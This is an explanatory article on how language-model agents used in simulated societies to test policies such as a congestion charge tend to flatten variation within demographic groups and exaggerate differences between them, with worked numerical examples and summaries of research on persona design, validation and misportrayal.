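# Stereotype flattening in simulated societies used to test policies

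## How a simulated society is used to test a policy

A simulated society is a population of software agents that interact in a shared environment. A large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) determines what each agent does. Each agent represents a citizen, voter or consumer, described to the model in a text called a persona. Researchers use these simulations to study collective outcomes, such as how many commuters change their route or what share of households take on debt. An analyst can test a tax on ten thousand agents and then try a different rate, whereas a government can rarely try one out on half the country. *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*, a Stanford policy brief by Willer, Liang and Bernstein, presents such agents as a way to ask "what if" questions about how people might respond to a change.

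Agents representing the same group are often too alike, and language models can make them match the popular image of that group more closely than real people do. A forecast based on such agents can describe the average citizen correctly but still get the policy's effect wrong.

### From hand-written rules to language models

Simulated populations are older than language models. In a classical agent-based model, a programmer writes the decision rule by hand. The standard example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation, in which households of two colours sit on a grid. Each household moves to an empty square if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours share its colour. The computer repeatedly applies this rule to every household and updates the grid. Even with this mild preference, the households tend to separate by colour, though none of them was seeking segregation.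 Modellers run many agents instead of reasoning about one typical person because the collective result can differ from anything the individuals intended.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, reduce any such simulation to two lines:

*B* = *f*(*P*, *E*)

*E*(*t* + 1) = *g*(*E*(*t*), *B*(*t*))

A decision function *f* determines behaviour *B* from the population *P* and the environment *E*. A second function, *g*, then determines how that behaviour changes the environment for the next step. In Schelling's model, *P* is the households, *E* is the grid, *f* is the one-line rule about neighbours, and *g* moves the households. Testing a policy means changing *E* while keeping *P* and *f* fixed.

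A language model takes the place of *f*. At each step the program assembles a prompt containing the persona, the situation and the available actions, and the model returns a choice. According to a review of the field, *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), most designs add modules for memory, reflection or summary, planning, and communication. The memory is typically a store of text records outside the model, from which the program retrieves the few relevant to the current situation. Reflection condenses many records into a general conclusion ("the 8:15 bus is usually late"), and planning turns the conclusions into a schedule. Generative Agents, the 2023 project that made the approach famous, gave these abilities to 25 characters in a small virtual town, where they kept daily routines and formed relationships.

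A language model is more flexible than hand-written rules, which cover only the circumstances their programmer thought of. It can produce a response to a leaflet about a new tax or to a neighbour's complaint. But its assumptions about human behaviour come from its training, so they are harder to identify and dispute than a rule such as "pensioners never cycle", which the programmer knows she wrote and anyone can read in the code.

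Computing power is another constraint, since each decision may require a call to the model. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes large simulations as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent's behaviour. Many builders give up some of that accuracy. MIT Media Lab's *New paper on Limits of Agency at AAMAS 2025* introduces AgentTorch, a framework that simulates millions of agents using what its developers call "LLM archetypes". The developers argue that for population-scale questions, the size of the simulation often matters more than the sophistication of individual agents. That may be true for the spread of a disease, but it is less obviously true when the result depends on how differently people react.

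### One run, step by step

An invented city of one million people is considering a charge on every car that enters its centre on a weekday. The council wants to know how many fewer cars will come in and who will bear the cost. The numbers below are also invented, but the setting is plausible, since *GATSim* (2025) simulates urban travel with agents that plan their days under the constraints of a transport network.

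The analyst first samples a population, here 10,000 agents, each representing 100 residents. Census tables supply the shares of each age group, income band and district, but matching each total separately is not enough. Aaru's *How a simulation works*, a guide from a company that sells simulated populations, explains that a population can match every total and still put retirees in classrooms and pay children executive salaries. For the congestion charge, income, car ownership, home district and working hours have to occur in realistic combinations, or the sample will lack people such as night-shift nurses who live beyond the last bus stop.

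Next, each row of data becomes a persona: "You are a 58-year-old hospital porter. You rent a flat in an outer district, own an old hatchback, start work at six and look after your mother on Tuesdays." Ordinary software provides the environment, with a road network, a bus timetable, prices and a clock. Each agent's memory starts with a few recent journeys.

Each simulated morning, the model receives the porter's persona, his relevant memories and the day's conditions, and chooses whether to drive, take the bus, travel earlier or stay at home. The traffic software counts the cars and computes how long every trip took. Those times are added to the agents' memories and affect their choices the next morning. If many people stop driving, the roads clear, and others may start driving again. A one-time survey of residents would miss this feedback.

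After thirty simulated days, the analyst copies the entire city and introduces the charge in only one copy. Everything else stays the same, including the random numbers where the software allows it. Zhang and colleagues call this forking a counterfactual branch. Suppose that a month later 4,000 of the 10,000 agents drive into the centre in the copy without the charge and 3,100 in the copy with it. The difference, 900 fewer drivers or nine percentage points, is the simulated *policy effect*. Because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, a careful analyst runs both branches several times and compares the averages. She also breaks the difference down by income and district, since the council's decision on exemptions depends on that breakdown.

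A policy's effect is the difference between what happens with the policy and what would have happened without it. If a café sells 180 cups of coffee on a Monday after raising its price, and would have sold 200 that same Monday at the old price, the effect of the rise is minus 20 cups. With real people, researchers can't observe the same Monday at both prices. So they either run an experiment, in which they assign the policy to some people at random, or find a natural experiment, in which something like an administrative boundary happens to divide similar people into those with the policy and those without.

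*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used paired runs of this kind with 12 million synthetic households. Each household could put off a purchase, borrow half the money for it, or borrow all of it. Every household chose twice, once with a purchase goal and a credit limit of 20,000 yuan each and once with both at 30,000. A compact language model trained on survey answers made the choices, and a separate ledger tracked each household's money for twelve months. The households did not interact, so this was a paired comparison without a simulated society. Raising the goal and the limit together increased average household consumption by about 2,887 yuan.

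That average covers enormous differences by age. Consumption rose by 9,162 yuan where the decision-maker was 25 to 34, and by 13 yuan where the decision-maker was 55 to 64. All 2,364,307 households whose decision-maker was 65 or older put off the purchase under both conditions. The Hong Kong team did not compare these choices with those of real older households, so it did not measure whether they were distorted. Still, some real pensioners do buy things on credit, and it is hard to believe that none would among 2.4 million households.

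### Flattening, stereotyping and homogenization

*Flattening* means that the agents representing a group vary less than the real people in it. Of ten real retired teachers, one might spend Saturday gardening, another looking after grandchildren, and another playing drums in a covers band. The simulated group is flat if all ten agents with the persona of a retired teacher spend Saturday gardening.

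*Stereotyping* distorts the differences between groups, making them larger than in real life or different in kind. Suppose that in a real office the younger staff drink an average of two cups of coffee a day and the older staff two and a half. A simulated office with averages of one and five exaggerates the difference. Stereotyping often matters in combination with flattening, in which the agents within each group are too alike. This combination is called *stereotype flattening*, and it makes an agent's group a much better predictor of its behaviour than a real person's group would be.

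*Homogenization* means less variation across the simulated population, whether or not it follows group lines. If everyone in the simulated office, young and old, orders the same soup, the population is homogeneous but not stereotyped. Some authors call this persona collapse. Stereotype flattening can occur without it, because the total variance in a population is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them. If variance within groups shrinks while variance between them grows, the total can look realistic, and an analyst who checks only the total will miss the flattening.

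Flattening is also a different error from getting a group's average wrong, as the congestion charge makes clear. Let each retired driver have a breaking point, the highest charge at which he or she would still drive into the centre. Among the real retirees these points lie evenly between £0 and £20, with an average of £10. Now compare two faulty simulations:

| Retired drivers | Average breaking point | Give up driving at £8 | Give up driving at £12 |
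|---|---|---|---|
| Real people, spread from £0 to £20 | £10 | 40% | 60% |
| Agents with the wrong average, spread from £4 to £24 | £14 | 20% | 40% |
| Flattened agents, all at £10 | £10 | 0% | 100% |

When the agents have the wrong average, every agent's tolerance for the charge is £4 too high. Once the analyst learns the true average, she can subtract £4 from each agent's tolerance and get the right answer at any charge. The flattened agents already have the correct average, so checking the average reveals no error, but they still predict that an £8 charge would have no effect and that a £12 charge would keep all retirees off the roads.

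Builders of these systems know about the danger. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, report that the known failures of simulated users include flattened variation within groups, amplified stereotypes, and models that ignore parts of the persona. Taillandier and colleagues add that diverse personas at the start do not guarantee diverse behaviour later, because the model's training may still pull the agents towards socially normal answers and an "average persona". They want researchers to test directly whether the agents behave diversely instead of inferring diversity from the input profiles.

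### Who builds these systems, and who uses them

Academic groups have built most of the open platforms. AgentSociety, meant as a testbed for social experiments, places more than 10,000 agents in a realistic city where they travel, work and spend. OASIS simulates social media with up to one million agents, partly because many actions don't call a language model and many agents are inactive at any given time. SocioVerse2, from Fudan University and partner institutions, is built to let researchers intervene in the middle of a run. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate it in seven case studies, two of which they class as policy simulation: residential segregation in Chicago and drug procurement. These are research exercises, and as far as the report shows, no city or health service commissioned them.

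Other teams concentrate on the personas. MatrAIx, whose organisers are at Harvard and MIT, has assembled 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, using a scheme of 1,290 attributes. Its stated purpose is to test AI systems and digital products, and its developers write that human evaluation "remains essential". A record becomes an agent only when someone pairs it with a model, and three language models drove all 18,189 of the project's evaluation trials, so the same few models can make the decisions for billions of different personas. The household simulation from the University of Hong Kong draws on 500 million synthetic personas with 36 fields each, which its developers offer as a way to study how household behaviour varies.

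Companies mostly use simulated societies for market research. *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026) reports that Simile, a company from the Stanford circle behind Generative Agents, raised $200 million in July 2026 at a $2 billion valuation. CVS Health used 400,000 of Simile's agents to work out how to get patients to take their medicine. Simile advertises an accuracy of 85–99%, by its own figures. In *The Simulation Company*, Simile writes that leading companies use its product to "rehearse earnings calls, model litigation outcomes, and test policy changes", but it names neither the policies nor any government. The polling organisation Gallup has partnered with Simile and is doing its own validation, according to *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter).

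Aaru, Simile's best-known rival, is valued at nearly $1 billion and has McDonald's and the consultancy EY as clients, according to Huxiu's *AI开始预测人类* (2026), a Chinese overview of the market. On its homepage, Aaru advertises questions about products, brands, customer segments and corporate announcements, and presents regulation as a condition that a client's strategy must survive. In its guide, Aaru says it cannot predict what one person will do next. It promises a distribution of responses across a population, which flattening would damage.

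Some sellers work close to politics. Artificial Societies offers government-affairs teams networks of personas that represent regulators, senior civil servants and legislators' staff, so that the teams can rehearse a position before presenting it to the real officials. Election campaigns are another potential market. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) discusses focus groups of simulated voters with researchers who study them.

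Far less use by public bodies has been documented. The clearest government example is Echo, a tool from Singapore's government technology agency. An official pastes in a draft announcement, and personas built from transcripts of real focus groups respond to it. When the team tried a sample announcement about wage subsidies, the small-business owner persona objected to the costs, and the "critical intellectual" persona asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. GovTech Singapore's *Before It Goes Public* describes the output as "hypotheses, not conclusions" and presents it as a way to sharpen focus groups, not replace them. Echo tests the wording of a message and does not estimate the effects of the wage subsidy.

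A university emergency-preparedness team came closer to testing a policy. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a year of work with that team on a simulated campus gathering, which grew to 13,000 agents moving and communicating during various emergencies. The results later shaped volunteer training, evacuation protocols and infrastructure planning. These decisions concerned crowd safety at one institution, which is very different from a tax or a city-wide charge.

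For ministries, the record is mostly proposals. *The Policy Test Lab* (2026), in the proceedings of a US defence acquisition symposium, presents a simulation tool but does not show that it has informed a decision. In Government Transformation's *Permission to go*, Ben Warner, co-founder of the British firm Electric Twin and a former adviser in Downing Street, suggests that the Treasury and the energy department could try out policies on synthetic audiences. He then explains how hard procurement rules make it to sell to these departments. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that governments are increasingly using such tools to predict public reactions, but it does not name any government that has done so.

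## Deciding what the policy question needs from the population

The council in the congestion-charge example might want to know what a trip into the centre is worth to the average driver, how many drivers an £8 charge would keep out, whether low-paid drivers would give up more trips than well-paid ones, or how many people would keep driving at almost any price because they have no alternative. Flattened agents can get the average right and the other three answers wrong. So before building any agents, the council's analyst should write down the number the decision depends on and work out how much of it comes from differences between people.

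### When an average is enough

To judge whether a new road is worth building, planners estimate the hours it would save and multiply them by what travellers would pay, on average, to save an hour. This works as long as the people who save the most time don't value it much more or less than everyone else.

Language models can estimate an average reasonably well. Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rank 13 ways of making the same drive, which differed in price, duration and whether there were trucks on the road. They told the model the traveller's income, sex, age and education and the purpose of the trip, collected 60 rankings for each combination, and used the rankings to calculate how much the model would pay to save an hour. The average was $7.92. The survey of real drivers that supplied the 13 options gives between $6.02 and $10.56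 after inflation. A planner who needed only a rough average could have used the simulated figure, but she would have needed the survey to know it was close enough.

### Counting people past a cutoff

A congestion charge is harder, because it makes some people stop driving and leaves others on the road. Suppose that each driver stops once the charge exceeds what the trip is worth to her, which is the breaking point from the earlier example of the retired drivers. The share who still drive at a given charge is then the share whose trip is worth at least that much. *LLM-SAA* (2026), a paper on setting prices with simulated customers, uses the same rule for purchases and calls the resulting curve the survival function. Raising the charge from *a* to *b* removes the drivers in between:

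share of drivers who stop = *F*(*b*) − *F*(*a*)

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of drivers whose trip is worth less than *x*. The formula depends on how many drivers have a trip value between the old charge and the new one, not on the average trip value.

Suppose the city has 400,000 drivers, whose values follow a bell curve with an average of £10 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of £4, so about two-thirds of them lie between £6 and £14. The agents' values also average £10, but with a standard deviation of £1, so about two-thirds of them lie between £9 and £11.

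| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of a trip | £10 | £10 |
| Drivers who stop when the charge rises from £6 to £8 | 15.0% | 2.3% |
| Drivers who stop when it rises from £8 to £10 | 19.1% | 47.7% |
| Charge that keeps out a fifth of drivers | £6.63 | £9.16 |
| Drivers who would still pay £18 | 9,100 | 0 |

Raising the charge from £6 to £8 deters many real drivers but almost no agents, so the policy barely works in the simulation. Raising it from £8 to £10 deters nearly half the agents. Although the agents have the right average, the predicted effect is less than a sixth of the real one in the first step and two and a half times the real one in the second. No single correction factor can fix both errors, because one is an underestimate and the other an overestimate. With these two curves, the agents react too little to a small increase when the charge is more than about £1.70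 from the average, and too much when it is closer. A council that used the simulation to keep out a fifth of drivers would set the charge at £9.16 and keep out 42%.

The assumption that the simulated standard deviation is one quarter of the real one matches almost exactly what Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) measured in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*. They gave GPT-5.4 the demographic profiles of 2,012 Singaporeans who had taken part in the World Values Survey and had it answer 27 questions about immigration and ethics, 30 times for each person. The simulated answers varied less than the real ones on every question. On average, their standard deviation was 24% of the human one when the model received the questions in small batches, and 23% when it received them all at once. When rating how justifiable euthanasia is on a scale from 1 to 10, people averaged 4.06 and the all-at-once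 simulation averaged 4.10. The standard deviations were 3.17 for the people and 1.05 for the simulation. Most of the simulated averages were less accurate. The typical error was about 0.4 human standard deviations, which would be £1.60 in the congestion example, so the example is generous to the agents. The survey concerned opinions, though, and the values drivers place on their trips might be compressed less, or more.

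The right standard deviation would not always be enough either. *LLM-SAA* points out that people asked what they would pay tend to name round numbers, so demand drops suddenly at multiples of five, and the best price is often exactly at a drop. A smooth bell curve with the correct spread would miss these drops. The simulated customers in that paper also favoured round numbers, which helped with pricing.

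Models can also get price responses wrong for reasons unrelated to flattening. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) revisits an experiment by Gui and Toubia in which 1,000 people considered 40 packaged products at random prices, from nothing to twice the usual price. The people bought less as prices rose. GPT-4o-mini bought most at middling prices, so its purchases rose with price over part of the range. Under the cutoff rule, a higher price cannot add buyers, however alike or varied they are, so an analyst should not expect more diverse agents to fix such a curve.

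### Effects on each group

The council also has to decide whom to exempt. Half the drivers are lower-paid and half are higher-paid. Among real people, the lower-paid drivers value the trip at £9 on average and the higher-paid drivers at £11, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 15 within each group. The agents show stereotype flattening, with group averages of £7 and £13 and a variance of 1 within each group.

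| Drivers who stop at a charge of £10 | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-paid | 60% | 99.9% |
| Higher-paid | 40% | 0.1% |
| All drivers | 50% | 50% |
| All drivers, if the lower-paid are exempt | 20% | under 0.1% |

An analyst who compared only the totals would find that the simulation matches reality exactly. But in the simulation, the charge stops nearly every lower-paid person from driving and doesn't change what higher-paid people do, so exempting lower-paid people appears to remove nearly all of the policy's effect. In reality, the exemption would preserve two-fifths of the effect, which the council might well accept.

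Pay explains about 6% of the variance among the people in this example and 90% among the agents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found gaps nearly as wide when it compared four models' answers with people's answers to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation in the models' answers. Yet when asked for the probability of each answer, the models gave an overall distribution for Americans that was close to the real one.

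They also tried to find the group that holds a view most strongly, as marketing and policy teams often need to do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the wrong group in half of the American cases and 72% of the international ones. Some of these mistakes would do little harm, because almost any choice is about as good when real groups barely differ. Inventing a division is more serious. On whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, education groups are less than 5 percentage points apart in the World Values Survey but were 74 points apart in the simulation.

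Simulated groups can also differ too little. In the GPT-4o experiment, raising a traveller's income from $15 to $50 an hour increased the value of an hour saved by only 30%, from $6.74 to $8.77. Yan and colleagues conclude that real travellers' values respond considerably more to income, and that this response depends on the purpose of the trip, whereas the model's response hardly did. A congestion simulation built on these values would probably make the charge look more evenly shared than it is. So an analyst can't shrink every difference between simulated groups on the assumption that they are all exaggerated.

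Models also generally do worse on questions about groups. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate people, reports that they score lower when simulating specific demographic groups than when simulating the general population on the same questions. *SimBench* deliberately uses questions on which real groups differ most, and describes the measured loss as an upper bound. Questions about policies with contested exemptions are likely to resemble these.

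### The extremes, and the spread itself

In the first example, about 9,100 real drivers would pay £18 or more, but the simulation contains none. These drivers might include carers or patients travelling to treatment, and a council planning a hardship fund needs to know how many there are. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds the same loss of minorities within demographic groups. When GPT-4 and several Llama models answered questions about abortion and immigration as members of a group, they often gave the majority's answer far more consistently than the real members did, so minority views can be underrepresented even when a model identifies the majority's view correctly.

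In the Singapore simulation, all 60,360 simulated respondents gave the same answer on eight of the 27 questions. One of those questions asked whether it is ever justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled. Every simulated respondent chose the strictest answer, 1 out of 10, while the real people averaged 2.51 and differed widely. A ministry that used such agents to estimate fraud in a new benefit would find no agents inclined to commit it.

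Other decisions depend on the spread itself. Suppose 600 former drivers switch to a route with ten buses an hour. If they spread out evenly over an hour, each bus takes 60 of them. If the agents all choose the 7:30, their average departure time may still be right, but 600 people are waiting for one bus. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites an evacuation simulation with a similar fault, in which personas produced differences between groups but individual agents took surprisingly similar paths. Where people copy one another, the spread can also determine whether a new habit catches on.

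### Matching the checks to the question

Wu and colleagues propose that researchers compare both the mean and the variance of simulated behaviour with human data, and limit their conclusions accordingly.

A simulation may get the population's mean right but show too little variance. Researchers may then draw conclusions about broad collective patterns, but they should be cautious about exact shares and frequencies and should not read much into what any single agent did. For example, in a game where players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess, GPT-4 agents reproduced the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66 but chose the numbers in between much less often than people do. Their choices are good evidence of which strategies are popular, but not of how popular each one is. If the mean is also wrong, the simulation may be unusable for conclusions about real people.

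Most policy questions are about a share or an amount, so caution is needed even when the mean is right. Wu and colleagues suggest a quick test: imagine replacing every agent with the population average, and check whether the question can still be answered. The question of whether a market can reach a stable state may pass. Questions about inequality, polarisation or particular subgroups fail. The congestion charge question also fails, because if every driver valued the trip at exactly £10, raising the charge from £6 to £8 would deter no one.

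An analyst who applies the framework only to the population as a whole can miss stereotyping. In the two-group example, the overall mean is correct and the overall variance is 10 instead of 16, an error the analyst might accept. If the simulated group averages were a little further apart, the overall variance would match exactly, but the stereotyping would be worse. The analyst therefore has to check the mean and variance inside every group whose outcome matters to the decision.

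Researchers often skip even the overall check. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025, chosen from leading AI conferences and highly cited papers. Fourteen compared their results with human data or published findings. All of these examined the mean, but only nine examined the variance. Seven of those nine found that the simulations varied less than people do. Wu and colleagues list the other two as comparable to people, but also note that no study explicitly claimed to match human variance.

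Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on differences between people, but only four of those nine checked both mean and variance, two of them through qualitative comparison with earlier literature. Three of the five studies with the least need for variety examined the variance, so the studies that most needed the check were, if anything, less likely to include it. The counts are small, and the ratings of need are the reviewers' judgment. A likely reason is that economists can compare simulations of simple games with decades of laboratory experiments, whereas researchers simulating opinion on a social network often have no human baseline.

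### When a simpler population will do

Identical agents can be a sensible choice. Schelling's segregation model needs only one rule for all its households. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) simulates travellers who all earn 25,000 Hong Kong dollars a month and choose between a free road and one or two toll roads. Because the travellers are identical, any change in traffic when the second toll road opens comes from the roads and not from who is travelling. But the simulation can't show which travellers a toll would hurt.

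A bolder defence of flattening holds that simulators have to generalise about demographic groups to remain manageable, and that flattening may even act as regularization, the statistical practice of simplifying a model so that it does not fit noise. The argument has some merit, since a survey may contain only three hospital porters in their fifties who look after a parent, and the average for a broader group may predict the next such porter better than those three do. In *Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) accept the need for abstraction but object that language models abstract without representing how beliefs and values vary jointly with age, class, race and experience of institutions. An analyst who knows what is typical of pensioners and of car owners still does not know what pensioners with cars will do. A traditional modeller may also ignore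 that combination, but does so deliberately.

The mathematics supports the defence under two conditions: each person's response is close to a straight line, and only the total matters. Suppose that drivers give up half a trip a month, on average, for every extra £1. A £2 rise then costs an average of one trip per driver, whether everyone gives up half a trip per pound or half the drivers give up one and the rest give up none. Where the response *r* curves gently with some personal trait, flattening the trait shifts the average response by approximately

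½ × *r*″(*μ*) × (*s*² − *σ*²)

where *μ* is the average of the trait, *r*″ is the curvature of the response, and *s*² and *σ*² are the variances among agents and people. A straight line has no curvature, so the error vanishes.

For flattening to be harmless, each person's response has to be close to linear. A steady historical relationship between price and total traffic is no evidence of this. Among the real retired drivers in the earlier example, each extra £1 removed another 5%, so the total fell in a straight line. But each driver made an all-or-nothing choice, and the total was straight only because their price limits differed.

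The defence also fails when the council cares who gains and who loses, even if the agents predict the traffic well. *Congestion tolling in the bottleneck model with heterogeneous values of time* analyses drivers who queue at a bottleneck, and counts both the toll and their time in the price of a trip. If all drivers are identical, the best toll leaves that price unchanged because the toll replaces the waiting. If drivers value time differently, those who place a low value on it lose and those who place a high value on it gain. The total benefit of the toll also shrinks as these values become more varied. A simulation with identical drivers would therefore overstate the benefit and show no losers.

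An analyst can find out how much a question depends on variety in the population before paying for any language model calls. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (2026) does something similar in a study of the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, widening or narrowing the spread in what drivers would pay to save time while holding the average fixed. In the invented city, narrowing the standard deviation from £4 to £1 raises the charge that keeps out a fifth of drivers from £6.63 to £9.16. The charge that raises the most money increases only from about £7.95 to £8.40, and a council that chose £8.40 would lose less than 1% of the revenue it could have had. It would still collect much less than it expected, because the flattened simulation overstates that revenue by 44%.

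## Building the agents, and how stereotypes enter

Once the council's analyst knows which differences between drivers matter, she has to build agents that differ in those ways. The hospital porter's persona gives his age, job, home district and car, but not the highest charge he would pay, because no census records it. The model has to infer that from the rest of the description and from what it learned in training about porters, renters and men of 58. The less information a persona contains, the more the agent's behaviour depends on the model's generalisations about similar people.

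### Four kinds of persona

The simplest persona is a demographic label, such as "You are a 58-year-old man who lives in an outer district," which the analyst can take straight from census records. The stereotype enters when the model has to answer a question about road charges from the label alone. Real people's demographics only weakly predict their opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a regression analysis in which persona variables accounted for less than 10% of the variance in most subjective tasks. Realistic agents with the same label should therefore differ a lot in their opinions.

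A survey gives the analyst more detail, provided they can get each respondent's answers and turn them into sentences. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this with World Values Survey data from twelve countries. One persona, about 60 words long, describes a 68-year-old Australian man who is strongly traditional, generally trusts others, belongs to a few community groups and is deeply attached to his Roman Catholic identity. Stereotypes can enter during the conversion, because people with different scores are all described as "strongly traditional", and the model then supplies the opinions a strongly traditional Catholic is supposed to hold.

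Agents with these personas were still too alike. After Ziaei trained a model further on survey answers, the standard deviation among simulated Nigerians was 11% of that among real Nigerians. Ziaei calculated that the best possible single guess for each persona would have kept about 31% of the real standard deviation, on average across countries. The model's answers therefore seem to leave out differences that the personas described.

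A builder without such a survey can give a language model the demographic label and prompt it to write a life story. This needs almost no data, but the model's assumptions enter twice, first when it generates the porter's hobbies, temperament and politics, and again when it uses the story to predict what he would do.

The most detailed personas come from real people's own accounts. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who based agents on two-hour interviews with a thousand people. The agents reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants did themselves two weeks later. This leaves less room for stereotypes, though the model's answers on topics the interview didn't cover, such as parking, are still guesses. Ziaei considers interviews far too expensive for most international survey research, so builders usually settle for less detailed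 personas.

*How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that personas behaved more alike as they became more elaborate, and that added detail often made a simulation less faithful. The success of the interviews suggests that the source of the detail matters. An interview adds information about the porter that his census record lacks, while a story that a model invents from that record does not, however vivid it is. Invented stories could still give a population realistic variety, but only if they varied the way real lives do.

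### When a model writes the life story

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested what happens as a model writes more of the persona. They sampled 1,000 people for each US state from census data and built four versions of this population:

- **Census only:** age, sex, race and state, with nothing written by a model.
- **Objective table:** a model adds facts such as income and occupation, mostly from fixed categories.
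- **Subjective table:** the model also fills in personality, hobbies, religion and political affiliation.
- **Life story:** the model writes a free-form description from the census entries.

Six open models produced about a million personas this way. The team then gave each persona to a model and asked whether that person would vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes, the personas based only on census data came closest to the real 2024 result. The more the model had written, the further left the simulated electorate moved, and with life stories the Democrats won every state. The same drift appeared in simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections, although the models had presumably seen those results in training. It also persisted when one model wrote the personas and a different one voted. Another model, Yi-34B, leaned strongly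 to the right, so models don't all err in the same direction.

The drift extended beyond elections. As the models wrote more of each persona, the simulated Americans increasingly preferred a $35,000 low-emission car to a more polluting one at $25,000, the humanities to science and engineering, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the method of writing personas changes the outcome, but not which version is right. Still, a council that tested a congestion charge on simulated people whom a model had made fonder of green cars would probably overestimate support for the charge.

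These experiments are evidence of a shifted average, and the map with every state in one colour also suggests homogenization. However, they measured only average opinions and votes, not how much agents varied within a group.

Longer persona descriptions were more positive and more subjective. Words such as "proud", "love" and "community" were common, while hardship was largely missing. Li and colleagues think this tone helps explain the skewed answers, though they did not test the idea by rewriting the same personas in a more neutral tone.

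For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their average day, their values and their hopes. Three models then answered the same questions while playing people with matching demographics, producing 1,512 personas. Participants of every race mostly wrote about work, family and things they liked. The models wrote about "heritage" and "resilience", and gave Hispanic characters an "abuela" (Spanish for grandmother). Race dominated the models' descriptions even when the prompt also gave the person's age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status. On one automated scale of positive tone, the Hispanic personas scored 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48.

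An analyst who reads a few personas may miss the problem because the personas are well written. Participants in *The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) found AI-written personas more informative and consistent than those written by people, although they noticed the stereotypes. Good records are a better safeguard. *Position: Synthetic Persona Needs Explicit Grounding and Standardized Reporting* recommends that researchers state where a persona's information comes from, whom it represents and which conclusions it can support. In the congestion model, such a record would show that the porter's age came from a census and his love of cycling from a language model.

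### Text about a group and text by a group

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) trace models' assumptions about groups to the fact that online text rarely states who wrote it. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant seldom mentions that she is blind, and a sentence containing the words "blind person" may well come from someone who can see. A model prompted to speak as a blind person therefore draws heavily on what other people write about the blind. Wang and colleagues use the term misportrayal for cases where the simulated member of a group resembles an outsider's imitation more than a real member.

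To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, combinations of the two, age and disability. For each identity, 100 members answered as themselves and 100 non-members answered as they imagined a member would. Four models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, gave 100 answers to each question from the perspective of each identity. Some questions were about what life is like for a member of the group, some were about political issues such as immigration, and some were about whether a message was offensive. Everyone answered in their own words, and the team used six measures to judge whether the models' answers were closer to the members' answers or to the non-members' imitations.

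Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity on the question about everyday life. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of outsiders in 23 of them for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, with 48 comparisons per identity, the figures were 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and 15 for White people. For example, when GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border. The effect did not appear on more constrained tasks, such as judging offensive messages.

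The high count for White people fits the argument. Wang and colleagues suggest that White Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that does mention it often comes from others. This is still a hypothesis, because they did not trace the answers back to training text. Members' and imitators' answers also often did not differ significantly, and in those cases a closer match to the imitators means little.

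The best evidence for the argument comes from an experiment that replaced "a Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because people's names often appear on what they write and their race usually doesn't. With names, the answers for Black men and women often moved closer to those of real members of those groups, though not all the way, and there were exceptions. Names made less difference for White men and women.

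People tend to see less variety in lower-status groups, so outsiders' descriptions could also make a group's members seem too alike. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had ChatGPT write 52,000 short texts about Americans of four racial or ethnic groups. The texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than those about White Americans. ChatGPT may have learned this bias from human writing, but the result doesn't prove that it did.

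### Treating a label as an essence

The prompt can also add a stereotype. "Speak from the perspective of a Black woman" implies that being a Black woman should affect the answer, even when the question is about bus timetables. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 used greetings such as "Hey girl!" when speaking as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" when speaking as a White man. The models' portrayals of different groups also differed more from each other than people's imitations of those groups did.

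Builders often add demographic labels simply to get a wider range of responses, for example when looking for possible harms of a new app. Wang and colleagues compared these labels with prompts based on political leanings, Myers-Briggs types, star signs and short descriptions of random people. On each of the four models tested, some alternative produced at least as wide a range as race, gender, age or disability. The random descriptions produced the widest range on three models, and star signs were among the best on the fourth.

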